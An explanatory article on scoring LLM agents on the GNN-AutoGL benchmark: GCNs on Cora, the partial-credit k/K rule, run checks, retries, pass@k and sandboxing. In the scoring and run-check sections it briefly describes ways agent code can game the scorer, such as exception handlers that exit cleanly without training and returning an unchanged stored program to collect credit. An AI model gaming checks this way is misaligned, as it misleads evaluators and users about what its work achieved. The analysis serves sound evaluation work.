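# Scoring LLM agents on machine-learning pipelines by running their code and checking key hyper-parameters

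## The task: building and training a graph neural network on request

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to measure how well large language models write and run code for machine-learning work. An agent is a model that works in steps, writing and running code or calling tools and then reading the results. The harness is the software that supplies the agent's tools, runs its actions and returns the results. In one kind of benchmark task, the agent receives a short written request to load a dataset, build a neural network with given settings, train it and report how well it performs. These steps form a pipeline, so an error in one spoils the steps after it. Because there is no single right answer, the scorer checks whether the code runs and whether its key settings are correct.

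Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of this kind, GNN-AutoGL, in *GraphTeam*. In the paper's example request, the agent must train a 2-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), a type of graph neural network (GNN), on the Cora dataset and report the accuracy. It must use AutoGL, a Python library for building GNNs, with hidden dimensions of 128 and 256 and a dropout of 0.6.

Claims about how much machine-learning work agents can do rest on scores of this general kind. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents in October finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the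 rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. For its September report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company used an "agentic classifier", which is another AI system, to decide whether tasks had succeeded, and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Anthropic uses a different measure. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic's figure of 26% for August is the share of AI research and development work that Claude "led", meaning that it did most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. None of these percentages means much without the rule for deciding what counts as a success. GNN-AutoGL tasks are far smaller, but their rule is short and public, which makes it a good one to examine in detail.

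### Cora and node classification

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that link pairs of them. In the Cora graph, the nodes are 2,708 documents, and an edge joins two documents when one cites the other. Each document has 1,433 features, numbers that record which words from a fixed vocabulary appear in it, and a label that puts it in one of seven classes. Node classification means predicting the labels of some nodes from the features, the edges and the labels of other nodes.

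Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the GCN and tested it on Cora. They trained it on 20 labelled documents per class, 140 in total, or about 5% of the graph. They used another 500 as a validation set for choosing settings and 1,000 as a test set for measuring the finished model. During training, the network uses the features and edges of all 2,708 documents, including the test documents, but not the test labels.

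Kipf and Welling list 5,429 edges for Cora, while *AutoGL* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes the library, lists 5,278, counting each undirected edge once. The counts probably differ because some pairs of documents cite each other, which makes two citations but one edge.

### What a GCN computes

An ordinary neural network would classify each document from its own words. A GCN layer first mixes each document's features with those of its neighbours, and then transforms the mixture. Kipf and Welling write one layer as

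$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row of numbers per node. It starts as the feature table, which has 2,708 rows and 1,433 columns. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and a 1 for each node with itself so that the node keeps some of its own information. $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of edges each node has, including the one to itself, and dividing by the square roots of these numbers stops nodes with many edges from dominating the rest. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The function $\sigma$ is a non-linear step, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

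In a chain of three documents, A shares an edge with B, and B shares one with C. Counting self-links, A has 2 links, B has 3 and C has 2. The first layer adds half of A's own features to $1/\sqrt{6}$ (about 0.41) of B's, then applies the weights and $\sigma$. Nothing from C reaches A in this layer. In the second layer, A receives B's row again, which now includes information from C. The number of layers therefore sets how far information travels along the edges, and a 2-layer GCN classifies each document from everything within two citations of it.

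The mixing greatly improves accuracy on Cora. Kipf and Welling's two-layer GCN classified 81.5% of the test documents correctly, averaged over 100 runs, while the same kind of network without the graph managed 55.1%. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 70.8% for one GCN layer and 79.8% for two, compared with 53.1% and 55.9% for one- and two-layer networks that ignored the edges. In Kipf and Welling's experiments, two or three layers did best, and beyond seven the plain version became difficult to train.

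### The settings in the request

A hyper-parameter is a setting that someone chooses before training, such as the number of layers, as opposed to the weights, which training finds.

The hidden dimension is how many numbers the network keeps for each node between layers. Kipf and Welling used 16. On Cora, their first weight matrix is 1,433 by 16 and their second is 16 by 7, with one column per class, which makes 23,040 weights in total. A hidden dimension of 128 would raise the total to 184,320. A wider network can represent more, but it can also more easily memorise its 140 training labels instead of learning patterns that apply to other documents.

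Dropout helps prevent memorising by setting a random share of a layer's values to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on just a few of them. A rate of 0.6 sets 60% of the values to zero on average. Kipf and Welling used 0.5 on Cora. Dropout applies only during training, and the network uses all of its values to make its final predictions.

The request gives two numbers for the hidden dimensions, 128 and 256, but a 2-layer GCN as Kipf and Welling define it has only one hidden dimension, because its second layer outputs the seven classes. The second number may go unused, or the two layers may produce 128 and then 256 values per node, with a further step turning the 256 into classes, which would bring the total to 217,984 weights. The reference program that Li and colleagues print passes both numbers to AutoGL in a list of settings for an "encoder", the part of a model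 before the final classifying step, which fits the second reading somewhat better. Since an agent can't ask which reading is meant, the safe course is to copy both numbers into the program as given and leave their handling to the library.

### Writing the program with AutoGL

AutoGL comes from Tsinghua University. Zhang and colleagues designed it to automate the choice of a graph model. Given a dataset, it can create extra features, search over network designs and hyper-parameters, train the candidates and merge the best into one predictor. It uses either PyTorch Geometric or Deep Graph Library (DGL) as the backend, the library that handles the underlying graph computations. Users can pick the backend by setting an environment variable. If they don't and both libraries are installed, AutoGL uses DGL.

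The program begins by loading the data. In AutoGL this takes one call, `build_dataset_from_name('cora')`, which also downloads the files. The agent has to know that name or find it in the documentation, because a wrong name, even a plausible one, stops the program with an error. Names can also change between releases, and Li and colleagues tested with version 0.4.0.

The agent next has to choose how to split the documents into training, validation and test sets, because the request doesn't specify a split. It could use the standard split that Kipf and Welling used, or draw a random split of the same size. They report 81.5% accuracy on the standard split and 80.1% on random ones. AutoGL also offers cross-validation, which trains several times and holds out a different part of the data each time. All three methods are acceptable, but they produce different results.

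To build the model, the agent selects `gcn` from the models that AutoGL's documentation lists for node classification (the others are `gat` and `sage`) and passes it the number of layers, the hidden dimensions and the dropout rate that the user stated. It must also choose many settings that the user never mentioned, or leave them to the library's defaults. For comparison, Kipf and Welling trained for at most 200 passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.01, and stopped early if the validation loss did not fall for 10 passes in a row. AutoGL stores the settings and builds the network later, because the number of input features is not known until any feature-creating step has finished.

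Training then runs through what AutoGL calls a solver, an object that manages the whole sequence. The example that Zhang and colleagues give for Cora sets up a solver that generates new features, tries both a GCN and a GAT (a graph attention network, a different design), searches for good hyper-parameters and combines the resulting models by weighted voting. This is fine as a demonstration, and an agent that copied it would get working code and a trained classifier. But the search could replace the dropout of 0.6 with another value, and the predictions would come from several models instead of the one 2-layer GCN the user wanted. To do as the user asked, the agent has to turn off most of the automation.

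Last, the program takes the trained model's predictions for the test documents, compares them with the true labels and prints the share that match.

An agent rarely has to get all this right at the first attempt. GraphTeam, which Li and colleagues built and tested, consists of five cooperating agents. One searches a store of library documentation and solved examples for relevant material, and another writes the program. The harness runs the program, and if it crashes, the coding agent receives its earlier code and the error message and tries again, up to three times. For ordinary graph puzzles, GraphTeam can fall back on an agent that reasons to an answer without code, but this doesn't help with Cora because nobody can train a network of this size by reasoning in words.

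### Two accuracies, and no answer key

"Accuracy" has two meanings here, which are easy to confuse because both are percentages and often appear in the same paper. Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the trained model classifies correctly. Kipf and Welling's 81.5% is a test accuracy, corresponding to 815 of the 1,000 test documents. Answer accuracy is the share of questions on which the agent's final answer matches the reference answer. The 97.8% that Li and colleagues report for GraphTeam on NLGraph, a benchmark of graph puzzles, is an answer accuracy, and no one trained a classifier to get it. In the Cora request, "accuracy" means test accuracy. An agent that does this task incorrectly can still print a higher test accuracy, such as 0.82, than the 0.80 printed by an agent that does it perfectly.

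For the five other benchmarks in their paper, Li and colleagues compare the agent's output with a stored answer and score it 1 or 0. This suits a question like how many edges a graph has, where any correct program prints the same number, but not the Cora request, partly because training is random. The weights start from random values and dropout zeroes a new random selection of values at every step, so the same program run twice will usually print slightly different test accuracies. Kipf and Welling averaged over 100 runs for this reason. Fixing the random seed, which determines the computer's sequence of random draws, makes one program repeatable, but two different programs can still print different accuracies unless they make the same draws in the same order.

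The other difficulty is that many different programs are acceptable. Two agents may choose different splits, learning rates, stopping rules or libraries, such as DGL and PyTorch Geometric, and both still follow the user's specifications. Comparing the text of their code with a reference program would fail nearly all acceptable programs.

For GNN-AutoGL, Li and colleagues give credit for each stated setting that the program gets right, provided the code runs. They don't score the test accuracy it prints, because a program can reach a similar accuracy with settings the user didn't ask for. A looser comparison, accepting any accuracy within, say, two points of a reference value, would catch a program that lost the graph's edges, since its accuracy would drop to around 55%. But it would probably also pass a GCN with 16 hidden units and a dropout of 0.5 when the user had asked for something else,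 because those are Kipf and Welling's own settings and they work well on Cora.

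## The GNN-AutoGL benchmark and its score

*GraphTeam* (Li et al., October 2024) introduces GNN-AutoGL, a benchmark of how well language models can deploy GNNs with AutoGL. Li and colleagues built it because the five graph benchmarks they borrowed from other researchers consist mostly of classic graph problems, such as finding a shortest path. GNN-AutoGL has 200 test problems, and a system may learn beforehand from another 160 training problems. All 360 come from one template.

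### One template, a few blanks

The template opens with more than a hundred words about graph theory, covering shortest paths, Hamiltonian cycles (round trips that visit every node once), subgraph matching and other well-known problems. None of this helps with the task. The request follows in one sentence, with blanks for the dataset, the Python library, the number of layers, the type of GNN, the hidden dimension and the dropout rate. It ends with an instruction for the agent to "predict the accuracy". Filling the blanks with Cora, AutoGL, 2, GCN, 128 and 256, and 0.6 produces the example request from the previous section.

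A GNN program has many more settings than these. Li and colleagues judged it too difficult to specify every one and have the model write matching code, so they check only a few. The encoder settings in their reference program also include an activation function and an entry called `eps`. Neither appears in the request, and an agent can set both freely.

The request therefore already contains every value that the scorer looks for. The agent has to put those values, such as a dropout rate of 0.6 for Cora, in the right places in a working program for AutoGL, a specialised library. The benchmark doesn't test whether the agent can choose good values, which is a large part of what a person training a GNN does.

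### The scoring rule

Suppose a problem specifies $K$ fields, which are settings that the request states and the scorer checks. The harness runs the agent's program. If the program fails, the score is zero. Otherwise, a Python script counts the number $k$ of fields with the right value, and the score is $k/K$.

For example, a request might specify four fields: the Cora dataset, a GCN model, a hidden dimension of 128 and a dropout of 0.6. A program that runs and gets everything right except the dropout scores 3/4. One that runs with the right dataset and dropout but trains a GAT with 64 hidden units scores 2/4. A program with all four values correct scores 0 if it crashes, even if the crash happens on the last line, while printing the test accuracy.

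Li and colleagues don't give a value for $K$. They name the dataset, model, hidden dimension and dropout as examples of key settings, which suggests four fields per problem, though the list may not be complete. It omits the number of layers, even though the request template includes it. If the script doesn't check the number of layers, a 3-layer network can earn full marks on a request for 2 layers.

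An agent with no working program scores zero on GNN-AutoGL, but the five borrowed benchmarks (NLGraph, Talk like a Graph, GraphInstruct, GraphWiz and LLM4DyG) score only whether the agent's answer matches the stored one. The agent can reach that answer by any method, including reasoning without a program or guessing on a yes/no question.

Exact matching has its own weaknesses, as the paper's results on Hamiltonian paths show. When asked for such a path, which visits every node once, GraphTeam scored 100% on NLGraph, 97.7% on GraphInstruct and 32.5% on GraphWiz. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to the complicated output format that GraphWiz's evaluation script requires. Faulty reference answers may also have contributed, since Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, called GraphWiz's test set for this task problematic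 and corrected it before running their own tests. The $k/K$ rule avoids both problems because it needs no stored result and no particular output format.

### How GraphTeam works

Besides its search, coding and reasoning agents, GraphTeam has a question agent and an answer agent. The question agent runs first and reduces the text to the problem, graph type, input data and required output format. The answer agent runs last and puts the result into that format.

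The search agent's knowledge base holds library documentation and solved problems, which Li and colleagues call "experiences". They ran the system on training problems and kept up to ten correct solutions for each type of problem. They then offered each solution as a hint on a separate set of validation problems and stored the one that led to the most correct answers. Their written procedure counts a solution as correct if it equals the reference answer, but GNN-AutoGL has no reference answer, so presumably they used a good enough $k/K$ instead. The search agent measures how similar each new problem is to the stored ones. If the similarity is above 0.85, it passes on only the stored solution; otherwise, it passes on documentation.

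Every GNN-AutoGL problem comes from the same template, so the stored solution is likely to be a working AutoGL program for almost the same request, with different values in the blanks. The coding agent then only has to edit that program instead of writing a new one.

### The results

Li and colleagues ran most of their tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They compared GraphTeam with four general-purpose systems that use the same model. AutoGPT and Open Interpreter each use a single agent, while AutoGen and ChatDev use several. ChatDev imitates a software company, with separate agents for jobs such as design and testing. They also tried Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming.

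| System | Language model | GNN-AutoGL score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.9 |
| Model alone | GPT-4o-mini | 3.3 |
| Open Interpreter | GPT-4o-mini | 8.8 |
| AutoGPT | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 |
| AutoGen | GPT-4o-mini | 28.1 |
| ChatDev | GPT-4o-mini | 34.5 |
| GraphTeam | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36.7 |
| GraphTeam | GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 |

These figures are historical and do not show how well current models perform. GPT-4o-mini on its own scored between 47.6% and 61.3% on the five borrowed benchmarks but 3.3% on GNN-AutoGL, where it could not reason its way to an answer. GraphTeam raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 1.9% to 36.7%, slightly above ChatDev running on GPT-4o-mini. Neither model changed between its two rows, so the surrounding system accounts for nearly all of the score.

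### What a score of 48.4 can mean

The benchmark score is the average over all problems, and programs that fail add nothing to it. Write $N$ for the number of problems and $R$ for the number of programs that run. Then

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{programs that run}} \frac{k_i}{K_i} = \frac{R}{N}\times\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{\text{programs that run}} \frac{k_i}{K_i}\right) = r \times f$$

where $r$ is the share of programs that run, and $f$ is the average share of correct fields among those programs. Very different agents can reach the same product:

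| $r$ | $f$ | $r \times f$ | What happened on the 200 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.484 | 1 | 0.484 | About 97 programs ran, every one with all its fields correct |
| 0.605 | 0.8 | 0.484 | 121 programs ran, with four fifths of their fields correct on average |
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.484 | All 200 programs ran, with fewer than half of their fields correct |

An agent like the one in the top row has trouble using AutoGL. Its code crashes about half the time, but when it runs, the user can trust the settings. The agent in the bottom row is worse to work with because it always delivers a trained model, but usually not the one the user wanted. Better documentation might help the first agent but would do little for the second, which needs to follow instructions more closely.

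Neither factor can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.484, which means at least 97 of GraphTeam's programs ran. We can infer little else from the total. With four fields per problem, the share of programs that were right in every field could be anywhere from 0 to 48%.

Li and colleagues report only the product, which they list in a table of "accuracy" beside the five answer accuracies and average with them. GraphTeam's "average accuracy" of 85.4% is the mean of all six columns, and without GNN-AutoGL it would be 92.8%. The headline gain of 15.3 points over the best competing system likewise averages five differences in answer accuracy with one difference in partial credit. A reader who sees 48.4 under "accuracy" will probably conclude that GraphTeam solved 48.4% of the problems, but that is true only if every program that ran was entirely correct.

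Reporting the parts separately would have been easy, and several of the same researchers had done much the same a month earlier. In *Can Large Language Models Analyze Graphs like Professionals?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced ProGraph, a benchmark of 512 problems that models solve by writing programs with six Python graph libraries. They report a pass rate, the share of programs that run, and an accuracy, which also requires a correct result (or, for tasks such as drawing, gives credit for calling the right library functions). Claude 3 Opus had a lower pass rate than GPT-4 turbo (55.9% versus 59.6%) but a higher accuracy (34.7% versus 31.2%).

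Dividing accuracy by pass rate gives ProGraph's counterpart of $f$, which is 0.52 for GPT-4 turbo and 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 turbo's code ran more often, but it earned less credit on average when it ran. On the graph-embedding problems, where a program has to learn a list of numbers to represent each node, GPT-4o had a pass rate of 32.6% and an accuracy of 5.8%, so its running programs earned less than a fifth of the available credit on average. $f$ was probably higher on GNN-AutoGL, because copying stated values into a program is easier than producing a correct result, but these figures are a good reason not to assume that it was 1.

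### Where the points go

Li and colleagues also removed parts of GraphTeam one at a time and ran it again with GPT-4o-mini, a procedure known as an ablation. On GNN-AutoGL the scores were:

| Part removed | Score (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | |
| Documentation | 46.9 | 1.5 |
| Reasoning agent | 46.4 | 2.0 |
| Answer agent | 45.8 | 2.6 |
| Retries | 44.3 | 4.1 |
| Question agent | 14.8 | 33.6 |
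| Stored experience | 4.8 | 43.6 |

Without the coding agent, the score must be zero. The average loss of 40.9 points reported for this ablation across all six benchmarks also implies this.

The small losses are hard to interpret. The reasoning agent doesn't write programs and the answer agent only tidies up output, so by the stated rule neither should affect the score, yet removing them lowered it by 2.0 and 2.6 points. Perhaps they affect the code in some way that Li and colleagues don't describe. The simpler explanation is that a language model writes somewhat different programs on each run, which can easily move a score on 200 problems by a couple of points. In that case, the 1.5-point difference for documentation means little. Documentation also had few chances to help in the full system, which consults it only when no stored solution is similar enough.

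Without stored experience, however, GraphTeam scored 4.8%, barely above the 3.3% of GPT-4o-mini alone, even though it still had its five agents, its retries and its documentation. The request contained the correct values either way, so $f$ is unlikely to have collapsed. If $f$ stayed about the same, $r$ fell to a tenth of its former level. Most likely, GPT-4o-mini could not write a working AutoGL program from the documentation but could adapt one that it was shown.

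The other systems in the main comparison had no stored solutions, yet ChatDev reached 34.5%, about seven times GraphTeam's score without stored solutions. ChatDev also used roughly 5.6 times as many tokens as GraphTeam across the benchmarks. GraphTeam's lead over ChatDev on GNN-AutoGL is therefore no evidence that its agents divide the work better. The lead may only reflect access to a solved example from the same template. Collecting solved examples is legitimate, and the training problems exist for that purpose, but a fairer comparison would have given ChatDev one too.

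Hu and colleagues also tested GraphTeam on 239 graph problems from programming competitions, which generally can't be solved by calling a ready-made library function. GraphTeam got fewer than 10% of the test cases right, while GPT-4o-mini without GraphTeam got 14.3%. They attribute GraphTeam's weak result to the same dependence on its knowledge base and existing library functions.

The 33.6-point loss without the question agent probably has to do with the template's long introduction, which that agent normally removes. Without it, the search and coding agents also receive text about shortest paths and Hamiltonian cycles, which may lead the search to the wrong material or the coding agent to solve the wrong problem. Either could explain the lower score. In both cases, much of the question agent's benefit comes from removing text that GraphTeam's own designers put in the benchmark. The loss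 might be much smaller with a template containing only the request.

Retries are the only part that should affect the score almost entirely through $r$, because the coding agent retries only after a failure. Allowing up to three retries raised the score from 44.3% to 48.4%. If the rescued programs had about the same share of correct fields as the others, about one in twelve of the programs that eventually ran did so only because of a retry. There are two possible explanations for this small effect. Many programs may have crashed and kept crashing, since the agent can learn from an error message that a function doesn't exist but not which one to use instead. Or few programs may have crashed in the first place, in which case $r$ would be close to 1 and the points would have been lost on incorrect fields.

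Lost fields are plausible because the stored solution has its own dropout rate and hidden dimension. An agent that edits the program carelessly can leave an old value in place, and the program will still run. Li and colleagues seem to have been aware of this danger, as their instructions to the coding agent include the line "Please disregard the example above while solving this real task." An agent that ignored this line and returned the stored program unchanged would have $r = 1$, and would still get credit for any value that the two requests happened to share. If the requests were spread evenly over the three node-classification models in AutoGL's documentation, it would get the model field right a third of the time.

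The ablations are fairly strong evidence that GPT-4o-mini without an example failed because its programs didn't run, but they don't show why the full system scored no higher than 48.4%. The cause could be crashes, values left over from the example, or both, and a table with $r$ and $f$ in separate columns would have shown which.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have published GNN-AutoGL scores for newer models. Researchers who have since compared their own systems with GraphTeam used other benchmarks. Hu and colleagues tested GraphTeam on five earlier sets of graph problems and their own competition problems, but not on GNN-AutoGL. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also left out GNN-AutoGL in *GTA*. They study how well a model can carry out a graph algorithm in words, and training a GNN doesn't help with that.

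The nearest successor to GNN-AutoGL is a separate benchmark, *GNN-CB* (Hossen, Selim and colleagues, 2026), which sets nine language models 18 GNN programming tasks, one of them on Cora. Hossen, Selim and colleagues call it the first benchmark to test whether models can complete such tasks from start to finish under realistic competition conditions, and their survey of related work doesn't mention GNN-AutoGL. The tasks differ from GNN-AutoGL's. A model receives a description of the data and the required output file, chooses the network and all the settings itself, and has up to five attempts to repair code that fails. The score comes from its predictions on hidden test data.

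Hossen and colleagues report a score for all 162 model-task combinations, so getting a program to run was evidently not the main obstacle. On Cora, test accuracy ranged from 55.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the best human participant reached 74.2%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger relative of the model that scored 1.9% on its own on GNN-AutoGL, reached 80.0%. Each figure comes from one run, so the order of the models may not be reliable.

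This makes it likely that a current model would score far above 48.4% on GNN-AutoGL, even without a stored example. It isn't certain, because AutoGL is much less common than the libraries most GNN programmers use, and an agent would have to write code for the version installed in the harness. If $r$ did approach 1, the score would depend almost entirely on $f$. A strong model should be able to copy four stated values easily, so the benchmark would then barely distinguish good agents from one another.

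Most of the failures that Hossen and colleagues found were in other parts of the program. They examined 20 cases in which a model scored at least 30 points below the best model on the same task. In eight the model had built the graph incorrectly, and in seven it had mishandled the features. Three more came from errors in indexing or reading the data, and only two from an unsuitable choice of model. GNN-AutoGL would rarely expose mistakes in building the graph or handling its features, because AutoGL's loading function supplies both ready-made and none of the four fields that Li and colleagues name would show such a mistake.

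## The run check: deciding whether the code executed

A program earns points on GNN-AutoGL only if it runs. The evaluator has to decide what counts as running, how many attempts the agent gets, and how much time, memory and network access its program may use. These choices can change a score by tens of points.

### From reply to verdict

An agent's reply usually mixes prose and code, so the harness first extracts the code. Li and colleagues tell GraphTeam's coding agent to put its program in a marked Python block. Hossen and colleagues ask for a plan and then a program, each in its own labelled section. They also cap each reply from most of their models at 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). An otherwise good program can fail at this stage if the model omits the markers or reaches the cap before the last line.

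The harness saves the code to a file and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the sandbox OpenAI built to test Codex, an early code-writing model. Generated programs are often wrong and may be harmful, so the sandbox had to stop them from altering the host machine or sending data out. It used gVisor to put a protective layer between the program and the host, and firewall rules to block every network connection the experiment didn't need.

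A sandbox also fixes the library versions. Li and colleagues used Python 3.10.14 with AutoGL 0.4.0. Without fixed versions, a program that ran in one month's evaluation might crash in the next.

The program then runs under a time limit. When it stops, the operating system records an exit status, 0 for a normal end and another number for a failure. The harness reads this number, the printed text and any files the program wrote. Text on the error stream is a poor sign of failure, because many Python libraries print warnings and progress bars there while working normally. The harness should also log why it stopped a program, since running out of time and running out of memory can both produce the same kill signal.

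### Five meanings of "it ran"

Evaluators use "it ran" for anything from a program that Python can read to one that delivers a usable result:

| Standard | What the harness confirms | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | Python can read the text as a program | It calls a function that doesn't exist |
| It imports | The libraries load | It passes a wrong dataset name or type of argument |
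| It exits without error | The exit status is 0 | It never trained anything |
| It trained a model | The weights changed, or a saved model exists | It made no predictions, or made them in the wrong format |
| It produced valid output | A metric or prediction file exists and has the right form | The result is incorrect |

Li and colleagues use the third standard, which is whether the code executes without errors. They don't say whether their script also looks for a trained model. Hossen and colleagues use the fifth, and their harness accepts a program only when it has written a prediction file with the right structure and contents. The equivalent for the Cora request would be a printed test accuracy between 0 and 1.

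The gap between the third standard and the fourth matters because of a common programming habit:

```python
try:
    from autogl.datasets import build_dataset_from_name
    data = build_dataset_from_name('core')      # should be 'cora'
    model = train_gcn(data, hidden=128, dropout=0.6)
    print('Test accuracy:', evaluate(model, data))
except Exception as error:
    print('Something went wrong:', error)
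```

This example assumes `train_gcn` and `evaluate` are working functions defined earlier in the file. The dataset name is misspelled, so the third line fails. The last two lines catch the failure, print a message and let the program exit with status 0. The same would happen if AutoGL weren't installed. A scorer that relied on the exit status and read the settings from the code would find the right model, hidden dimension and dropout, and award 3/4 to a program that never loaded a graph.

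An agent may write such a handler without intending to deceive, because programmers often use them to keep a service running. Programs that fake a run are a separate issue. The handler can also hurt the agent, because a harness that detects no error won't offer a retry, which the agent could have used to fix a one-letter mistake. Requiring a valid metric solves both problems.

The exit status can mislead in the other direction too. A program may train the model, print its accuracy and then crash while drawing a chart the user didn't request. It fails by the third standard, although the user has the number they wanted.

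### Retries

The run check is easier to pass if an agent can read its error message and try again. Le, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *iML*, using a system of the same name that writes complete machine-learning pipelines. They tested it on 20 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past competitions on the website Kaggle, and varied the number of repairs it could make. With no repairs, 40% of runs ended in a valid submission. Allowing one repair raised this to 60%, and allowing ten raised it to 90%, but allowing twenty brought no further gain. The same system with the same language model could therefore score 40% or 90%, depending on how many repairs it was allowed.

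With a single attempt, the rate depends largely on whether the model already knows the library. If the model can repair its code, the rate also depends on how informative the error messages are and how well the model uses them. The effect of retries varies a great deal between tasks. They added only 4.1 points to GraphTeam's score on GNN-AutoGL, but Li and colleagues found that removing them cut the score on the hardest categories of NLGraph from 98.1% to 40.3%.

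The number of attempts is easy to misread. Li and colleagues describe at most three retries and Hossen and colleagues at most five repairs, but the loops in their papers stop after three and five attempts in total, including the first. Reporting the share of programs that run after each attempt would remove the ambiguity and let readers compare systems with different limits.

### Pass@k

Another way to give an agent several chances is to let it start afresh each time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate $n$ attempts at each problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the number $c$ that pass, and compute

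$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain no pass, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems. Suppose an agent makes 5 attempts at one problem and 2 of them pass. There are 10 ways to choose 3 attempts out of 5, and one of these groups contains no pass. Pass@3 for this problem is therefore $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$.

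Chen and colleagues show that using the pass rate of 2/5 to compute $1 - (1 - 0.4)^3 = 0.784$ gives a biased estimate. The formula assumes the same failed attempt could be drawn more than once, and its result is too low on average. Making exactly $k$ attempts and noting whether any passed would be unbiased but noisy, so they generated 200 attempts per problem for values of $k$ up to 100.

Allowing more attempts can greatly change the result. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. A problem counted as solved if an attempt passed a set of tests for correct behaviour. On GNN-AutoGL, an evaluator would have to specify whether a pass means that the code runs or that it runs with every field correct.

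Five attempts with repairs are not the same as pass@5. The chance of success within $k$ attempts at one problem is

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ passes after all earlier ones have failed. With independent attempts, every $p_i$ is the same. With repairs, $p_2$ can be much higher than $p_1$ if the error message names the bad argument, or close to zero if the agent keeps patching code around a function that doesn't exist.

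The iML figures look like a mixture of the two. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success on every task, at least one of eleven attempts (the first plus ten repairs) would succeed 99.6% of the time, but Le and colleagues measured 90%. Part of this shortfall would appear even if attempts at the same task were independent, because some tasks are much harder than others.

Independent attempts also have to differ from one another. Hossen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 wherever the provider allowed it. At that setting, five fresh attempts would be nearly identical, so pass@5 would hardly exceed pass@1. Hossen and colleagues left pass@k for future work. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

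Pass@k reflects what a user would get only if someone can pick out the attempt that passed. This is easy if passing means running, but if it means having the right settings, the user has to read the programs. Repair produces one final program, but a loop that stops at the first program to run without an error accepts any change that removes the error. If a dropout setting causes a crash, for example, the agent can correct its format or replace it with another value, and either version will pass the run check.

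### Failures that aren't the agent's fault

Suppose a user asks for a GCN with no dropout. An agent could write the dropout rate as `0` or `0.0`, which are numerically equal. But in AutoGL's source code, the GCN for the PyTorch Geometric backend accepts only a float (a number stored with a decimal point), `None` or a list of these, and stops with a `TypeError` if it receives the integer 0. The program with `0` therefore scores zero under the $k/K$ rule, while an otherwise identical program with `0.0` can get full marks.

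The code compares exact types, so it would also reject a sensible value like 0.6 if it were stored as one of NumPy's own number types. The same file sets the default dropout to the integer 0, so an agent that left the setting out would get the same error, unless another part of AutoGL converted the value first. It is hard to blame an agent for choosing a value that the library itself uses. But the error message lists the accepted types, so an agent with one retry should be able to fix the problem. The result may also depend on which backend the evaluator installed, because the GCN for DGL is separate code and might not contain the same check.

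Network access causes similar problems. AutoGL downloads Cora when a program first loads it, so in a sandbox without a connection every correct program would crash unless the evaluator had already stored the files there. Hossen and colleagues provide the data and tell models not to download anything. *ML²B* (Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 35 Kaggle competitions with instructions in 14 languages, allows some access. Its grading sandbox lets programs reach sites that host models and libraries but blocks Kaggle and GitHub, where a program might find solutions.

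Libraries also change after a model's training data ends. Trofimova and colleagues print a failed program in which the agent passed the argument `early_stopping_rounds` to a training function in LightGBM, a library for decision trees. The argument had worked for years, but version 4.0.0 removed it. Whether this is the agent's fault depends on what it could have known. An agent that can run code in the sandbox can look up the installed version, but a model that must answer in one reply has to guess if the version isn't stated. This may partly explain GPT-4o-mini's 3.3% on GNN-AutoGL, since the example request names AutoGL but not its version.

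Even well-tested software can fail for lack of memory. Trofimova and colleagues ran AutoGluon, an established library that builds models automatically without a language model, on 15 of their competitions, and on two it needed more memory than their graphics card had. An agent that failed on those two tasks may have written a program that would have worked on a card with more memory.

Sometimes code fails because of a flaw in the task. Le and colleagues describe a bird-sound identification competition whose instructions didn't make clear how the audio files matched the labels. iML guessed wrong, and its program crashed and couldn't be fixed. Every other system they tested also failed.

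The most useful safeguard is to run a known working program in the sandbox before testing any agent. If it crashes, the evaluator should repair the environment or drop the task. AutoGluon's two failures would have been such a warning. Trofimova and colleagues also build the agent's and grader's environments from the same image, a stored copy of the system and its libraries, so that a program that works for the agent runs with the same versions during grading. When a program runs out of time or memory, rerunning it with higher limits can show whether the limit was the only problem.

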